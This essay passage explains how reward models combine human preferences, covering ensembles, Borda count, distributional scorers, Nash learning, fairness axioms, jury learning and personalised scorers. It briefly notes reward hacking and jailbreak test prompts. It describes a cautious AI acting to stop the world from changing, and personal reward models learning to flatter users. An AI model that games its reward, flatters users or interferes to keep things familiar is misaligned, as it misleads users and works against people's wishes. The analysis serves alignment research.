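Later research has tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested a single reward model with three small output layers that each give a score. Reinforcement learning with this model led to about the same quality as with three separate reward models, again as measured by a larger reward model. The combined model also needed only one pass through the training data, while each separate model received three. But its three outputs share almost the whole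 network, and the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that shared parts lead to shared errors.

*UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several other designs. Some developers give each member its own small set of changes spread through a shared network, which resisted reward hacking better than separate output layers did. Others average the parameters of several reward models, so only one model has to run. Another design uses a *mixture of experts*, a network with specialised parts that handle different inputs, though each score then generally takes more computation. *UMM-RM* proposes merging the experts into one model. These designs reduce the computation needed to use many members, but merging the members into one model also removes the separate scores whose disagreement could have served as a warning.

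Any rule that picks out one member's score has a more basic problem, which is that scores learned from comparisons have no natural zero. One reward model's scores might all be 100 points lower than another's. The minimum would then always come from the first model, and the second would have no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

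### What caution costs

A cautious rule can also reject good options. Suppose nine of the diner's models give a new dish 20 and the tenth, trained only on familiar food, gives it 5. The mean is 18.5, and subtracting the standard deviation still leaves 14, so an AI using either rule would recommend the dish over the ordinary meal. The minimum is 5, so a diner whose AI used the minimum would never try it.

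In a discussion of *Goodhart*, a reader pointed out that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past and people want AI to invent new technologies. Advice to choose options the models agree on doesn't help if they disagree about all of them. *Goodhart* itself concedes that methods that limit an AI's effects could hold back anyone who wants to change the world on a large scale.

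A cautious AI might also interfere with the world to keep it familiar. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, strange objects that may count partly as cubes and partly as eggs begin to arrive on the sorting robot's conveyor belt, and the robot can press a button to stop them. If the robot lets an object pass, it may lose points for both a cube and an egg, and if it puts the object in a bin, it may choose the wrong one. For an object that is half cube and half egg, using the scores from before the meta-preferences are applied, Armstrong's formula makes pressing the button worth up to 3.22 points, about a third of the value of putting a cube in the right bin. The button does no harm in the example, but an AI that applied the same reasoning to people might try to prevent them from changing.

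Choosing a rule therefore means choosing which of a person's concerns should prevail. With the minimum, any one concern can block an action. With the median, the majority can override a serious warning, and with the mean, the concern that produces the most extreme scores has the most influence. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, argues that every technical choice in preference learning is a choice about values, including the decision to override what people say they prefer. How ties are broken can also matter. Steiner imagines an AI that settles every evenly balanced moral question in favour of the answer that produces more paperclips. No single decision would look clearly wrong, but few people would want their dilemmas settled that way.

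Designers could let the person choose the rule, since people have meta-preferences about it. But those meta-preferences can also conflict, and the AI needs some rule for combining them. Armstrong starts with a standard method that the person's meta-preferences can modify in limited ways. He accepts that designers may be unable to avoid overriding some people's wishes, because most people have never thought much about how to combine their own preferences. He asks designers to notice when they do this.

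## When people disagree with each other

Designers can at least ask a person with conflicting preferences how to settle the conflict, but when two people disagree, neither can answer for both. Developers nevertheless fit most reward models to comparisons from many people, and the resulting model gives each reply a single score. The fitting procedure therefore has to settle the disagreements somehow, even if nobody has chosen a rule for it.

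### The voting rule inside a scorer

Suppose five people judge three replies to a customer who asks whether a screen is worth its price. A is a one-line answer, B is a detailed answer, and C says the same as B in clumsier words. Three people like short answers and rank the replies A, B, C. The other two like detail and rank them B, C, A.

A beats both B and C by three votes to two, but a standard scorer fitted to all these comparisons ranks B first. The table shows the share of judges who prefer each reply to each of the others, along with the fitted scores, where A's is set to 0.

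| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 | −1.24 |

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this holds in general. A scorer fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks replies by their average win rate, a voting rule known as *Borda count*. It does this because, at the best fit, each reply's predicted win rates have the same average as its real ones. If the predicted average were too low, raising the reply's score would reduce the loss. In the example, the scorer predicts that B beats A 58% of the time and C 82%. The true figures are 40% and 100%, but both pairs average 70%.

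The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, and a scorer that can give each reply any score. The proof covers any *hidden context*, which is anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the scorer's input, such as who the judge is, which instructions they received or what day it was. If hidden context only adds the same kind of random noise to every reply, the scorer still ranks replies by their average benefit. The ranking can be wrong when people differ more about some replies than about others.

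B is a defensible winner, since no judge ranks it last and two of the five rank A last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that Borda count favours widely acceptable replies over those backed by a narrower majority, and that its critics think this rewards blandness. Training can turn a small lead into a model that writes the leading reply almost every time. If the starting model is equally likely to write each reply and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1, the best policy writes B about 95% of the time.

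B's lead also depends on C, which nobody ranks first. Without C, A would beat B three votes to two. Language models often write several versions of the same answer, so the scores depend partly on which versions the policy happened to produce. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to replies with many near neighbours. The correction depends on how developers measure similarity, and its guarantee assumes that small changes in wording have little effect on people's choices. That isn't true of B and C, because everyone prefers B to C.

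Some developers replace the individual judgements on each pair with the majority's verdict before fitting the scorer, which looks like routine data cleaning. According to Halpern and colleagues, the scorer then ranks replies by how many other replies they beat by majority vote, which is the *Copeland rule*. This changes the winner to A.

People who understand the rule can also exploit it. If the three judges who like short answers pretend to prefer C to B, the average win rates become 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B, and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators may therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

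Majority contests don't always produce a winner either. Suppose one judge ranks three replies A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each judge is consistent, but the group's preferences form a cycle. Every reply has an average win rate of 0.5, so the scorer gives all three the same score, as it does when one customer's preferences are circular.

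Every voting rule has some flaw. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) sets out the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem: a rule should produce a consistent ranking from any set of individual rankings, respect unanimous preferences, and rank A against B based only on how people rank those two. With three or more options, the only rules that meet all these conditions always copy the same person's ranking.

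### How much people care

Comparisons also leave out how much each choice matters to people. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from its mostly high-income customers. The assistant can mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose the mention costs 80% of customers 1 point of benefit, because they would rather read something else, and is worth 10 points to the other 20%. The average benefit is

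0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2

but the mention loses four comparisons out of five, so training removes it.

The scorer may not rank an option first even if it has both the highest average benefit and majority support. In another of their examples, option X gives 60% of people a benefit of 10 and the rest nothing, Y gives 90% of people a benefit of 3 and the rest 1, and Z gives everyone 2. X has the highest average benefit, 6, and beats each of the others with 60% of the vote, but the scorer ranks Y first because Y beats Z with 90% of the vote.

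No method can reliably recover the average benefit of a reply using only data on which replies people prefer. Suppose one reply is worth 0 to everyone, and a second is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, so its average is 1. If the second reply were worth 1 and −3 instead, its average would be −1. Half the people would choose the second reply in both cases, so the data would be the same.

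Halpern and colleagues report that a single comparison per person can't distinguish a population in which everyone is indifferent from one split between two opposing camps. Under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out what kinds of people the population contains. The time people take to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel.

### Scores that show disagreement

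Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, in which the scorer gives each reply a range of possible scores. In one version, the range is a bell curve with an average and a spread (its standard deviation), and

P(A over B) = Φ((average of A − average of B) / √(spread of A² + spread of B²))

Φ is the function that turns a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. The wider a reply's spread, the less its win rate depends on which reply it is compared with. In the five-judge example, A wins 60% of its comparisons with both B and C, even though everyone prefers B to C. Scores that would fit these results closely are an average of 2.8 with a spread of 10 for A, 0.5 with a spread of 0.1 for B, and 0 with a spread of 0.1 for C. A then ranks first by average, and its wide spread shows that opinions of it are divided.

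Developers can examine the replies with wide spreads themselves, or they can have the system choose cautiously by comparing the scores at the bottom 1% of each reply's range. Reply A's score there is −20.5 and reply B's is 0.27, so the system chooses B. This method resembles penalizing disagreement in an ensemble of reward models. But more data may bring an ensemble's members into agreement, while it won't remove the disagreement between judges that this spread reflects.

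The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's public comparisons, where annotators chose the more helpful reply in one part of the data and the less harmful reply in the other. The prompts often revealed which criterion applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite criterion. They then fitted scorers built on a 7-billion-parameter language model. For a further test, they collected 187 pairs of replies to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe reply and one harmful one.

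| Scorer | Ranked the harmful reply higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread, both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, choosing cautiously | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten score levels, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, choosing cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

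The distributional scorers did worse than the standard one until the researchers added the cautious rule, but they detected the mixture of criteria without any labels for it. In the version with an average and a spread, differences between replies accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the combined data.

The evidence is limited. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time when it used the same criterion, and the researchers tested how the scorers ranked replies but did not use them to train a policy. Caution is also not always the right response to disagreement. The Pell Grant divides opinion because it matters so much to a minority, and a rule that penalises disagreement could give an AI system another reason not to mention it.

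### A policy that no other policy beats

A range of scores still summarises each reply separately. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a *preference model*, which takes two replies and predicts how likely a randomly chosen person is to prefer the first. The model can represent a cycle, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because it doesn't have to place the replies on one scale. With unlimited data, its prediction for A and B also doesn't depend on whether the comparisons included C.

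They then look for the policy with the highest win rate against its strongest rival. On average, this policy wins at least half of its comparisons with any other policy. In game theory, two players who both use it are in a *Nash equilibrium*, which gives the method its name. The policy always writes A with the five judges, and writes each reply a third of the time with the three-judge cycle. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) connects the method to *maximal lotteries*, an older voting rule that chooses between options at random, with probabilities based on the majority margins.

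In an example from Munos and colleagues, one group of people prefers reply 2 to reply 1, a second prefers 1 to 3, and a third prefers 3 to 2. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, a policy trained to maximise a standard scorer's output always writes reply 1. If the first group becomes slightly larger than the others, the policy switches entirely to reply 2. With the original shares, a policy trained with Nash learning writes replies 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%, and these change only gradually as the groups change size.

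Nash learning does little for a minority when there is no cycle. It gives the five judges A every time, although two of them rank it last, and it would also leave out the Pell Grant. Even with a cycle, each person gets their favourite reply only some of the time, because the policy has no information about who is asking.

Halpern and colleagues describe a guarantee about average benefit, assuming that benefits range from 0 to 1 and that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in benefit multiplied by a reliability number η. When η is large, Nash learning achieves at least about 2/η of the best possible average benefit, and no method can guarantee more from one comparison per person. Borda count can guarantee at most about 1/η. If η is 20, Nash learning guarantees roughly 10% of the best possible average and Borda count at most about 5%, so even the best guarantee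 is weak.

Munos and colleagues train the policy by having it and an opponent each write a reply, and they use the preference model's prediction as the reward. The opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the starting model. In a test on summaries, another language model, PaLM 2, chose the best version's summaries over those of a policy trained by ordinary RLHF 59.8% of the time. The figure was 48.9% when the opponent was only the current policy and 14.8% when it was only the starting model.

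Munos and colleagues say they didn't run the experiment to show that Nash learning is better, since the two methods used different models of preference and a fair comparison would need more work. The experiment also doesn't test how Nash learning handles disagreement between people, because a single language model made all the judgements.

### Rules with stated guarantees

Developers can also start from properties that a fair rule should have. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) examines two. *Pareto optimality* requires that if everyone prefers one reply to another, the scorer ranks it higher. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if the majority verdicts form a consistent ranking that the scorer can express, the scorer reproduces it. For the five judges, that ranking is A, B, C, which Borda count does not reproduce, so it fails the second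 test.

Borda count satisfies the first property when every reply can have any score. But practical scorers have to score new replies, so they calculate scores from features that replies share. Ge and colleagues study *linear* scorers, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. They prove that a linear scorer fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss, or with many similar losses, can violate both properties.

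The problem is that the scorer uses the same weights for every comparison. Suppose everyone slightly prefers polite replies, but people disagree about how much detail they want. If most comparisons involve detail, a small negative weight on politeness may help the scorer predict those comparisons. The scorer would then rate the ruder of two otherwise identical replies higher, even though everyone prefers the polite one. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

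Ge and colleagues propose a rule that satisfies both properties. It fills the ranking from the top, trying replies in order of how many majority contests they win. A reply gets the next place only if a linear scorer can rank it there without contradicting a unanimous preference. The rule assumes that a linear scorer could reproduce each person's own ranking.

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, show what happens without that assumption. Suppose a scorer multiplies each reply's length by a weight, and three replies have lengths 0, 1 and 2. It can rank the longest or the shortest first, but not the middle one, even if everyone likes it best. With a weight of 1, adding a correction of 1.001 to the middle reply gives scores of 0, 2.001 and 2, which puts it first. The researchers find the smallest corrections that satisfy the chosen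 properties, and use their total size to measure how far the scorer is from satisfying those properties without corrections.

These corrections apply only to replies already in the data, so they don't help with new ones. The researchers therefore also propose a way to choose the weights so that the scorer breaks fewer of the rules even without corrections. On a human preference dataset that records each annotator's answers separately, this method reduced violations by about 16% compared with standard fitting.

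### A jury with chosen members

Even a fair rule counts only the people who supplied the comparisons. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which the person building the system decides who should be represented. A model learns to predict each annotator's judgement, and the builder specifies how many seats on a jury should go to people with particular characteristics. The system then draws many juries that fit the description and predicts every juror's verdict. It averages the verdicts within each jury and takes the median of those averages.

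In the college example, a jury of ten that matched the customers would have two low-income members, and 20% of its votes would favour mentioning the grant. If the builder gave low-income students five seats, support would rise to 50%. A jury makes this choice explicit, whereas a standard scorer reflects the mix of people in the data. But a builder who wants a particular verdict can still choose a jury that will give it.

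The method also needs information about each annotator and accurate predictions of their judgements. The digital twins built from survey answers varied less than real people and predicted individual differences poorly. Jurors simulated that way would agree too often, and a low-income juror might vote much like everyone else. Models trained on each annotator's past judgements of the kind of content being judged may do better.

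*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applies the idea of a jury to reward models. It learns a small set of shared scorers and gives each person a set of weights for combining them, which avoids fitting a separate scorer for each potential juror.

### A model for each person

The same approach can produce a personal scorer for each user. Suppose a shared scorer for brevity gives the one-line reply 1 and the detailed reply 0.2, while a shared scorer for detail gives them 0 and 1. For a customer with weights of 0.8 for brevity and 0.2 for detail, the replies score 0.8 and 0.36, so the one-line reply ranks higher. For a customer with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, they score 0.3 and 0.76, so the detailed reply ranks higher. A new user only has to answer enough comparisons to estimate their weights.

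This depends on learning the right shared scorers. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) studies when the data contain enough information to learn them, and emphasises the role of differences between users. For example, if everyone in the data gave brevity and detail the same relative weight, their choices would reveal little about how to serve someone who weighed them differently. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) learns a shared set of preference directions even when the data don't record who made each choice. *EpiPersona* (2026) warns that a few simple dimensions may not capture the diversity of people's preferences.

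Training a separate policy for every user takes a lot of compute. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) describes two options that take less, in which all users share one policy. Each user's personal scorer can be used to guide the policy during generation or to select from several finished drafts.

The evidence that personal scorers work well is still weak. Ma and colleagues found that even leading reward models often fail to identify which of two good replies suits a particular user. Predicting how one user differs from the average remains the hardest part.

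Developers can also represent disagreement without identifying each user. Halpern and colleagues describe sets of scorers that, taken together, split on each pair of replies in the same proportions as the population. For the five judges, one scorer with a weight of 60% would rank the replies A, B, C, and another with 40% would rank them B, C, A. The system could choose a scorer at random, show the best reply from each, or let the user pick one.

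### Who chooses the rule

Even for the small examples, the choice of method changes which reply people receive.

| Method | Five judges | Three-judge cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Standard scorer | B | All equal |
| Scorer fitted to majority verdicts | A | All equal |
| Nash learning | A | Each a third of the time |
| Random choice from a set of scorers | A 60% of the time, B 40% | Each a third of the time |
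| Accurate model of each person | A for three people, B for two | Each person's first choice |

Letting each user decide, as in the last row, suits questions of taste, such as how long a reply should be, because no one else has to read the reply. It doesn't resolve disagreements over requests that affect other people. For example, a customer may want help writing false reviews of a rival shop, whose owner has had no say in that customer's reward model.

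A random sample of the public could decide such cases, which would be fairer than relying on whichever customers happened to leave ratings. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* argues for using voting theory when people's feedback conflicts. However, low-income students would still have been a minority in a sample that matched the population, so its members would need to discuss the grant or say how much it matters to them. Someone would also have to choose the questions and the voting rule.

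Developers can instead write the principles themselves, as Anthropic does for Claude. Principles can protect a minority that would lose a vote, and outsiders can read and criticise them. The objection is that a company then decides for people who never chose it. Halpern and colleagues add that preferences still have to be combined, since people may disagree about which principles to include, and that someone has to use judgement when two principles conflict. The Collective Constitutional AI project combined the second and third approaches by using public input to help write the principles.

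Halpern and colleagues note that tailoring an AI system to each user could narrow the information users receive and reinforce what they already believe. A model of one user's judgement may also reward flattery more effectively than pooled ratings do, because it can learn how that user likes to be praised. If the user then rates the flattering replies highly, the model learns to favour them even more.

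One way to handle disagreement is to let shared limits overrule personal preferences. The system would first reject replies that break the limits, then choose the remaining reply with the highest personal score. Suppose a model of a customer's judgement gives a false compliment 0.9, a selective but true one 0.7 and frank advice 0.5. A rule against false statements removes the first reply, but the system still sends the second. For the system to send the frank advice, the limits would also have to cover misleading omissions, which are harder to define and detect.

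Someone still has to set shared limits, but this requires less agreement than choosing the best reply. People only have to agree on which replies the assistant must never send, and those who want very different replies may still agree that it shouldn't lie to them.
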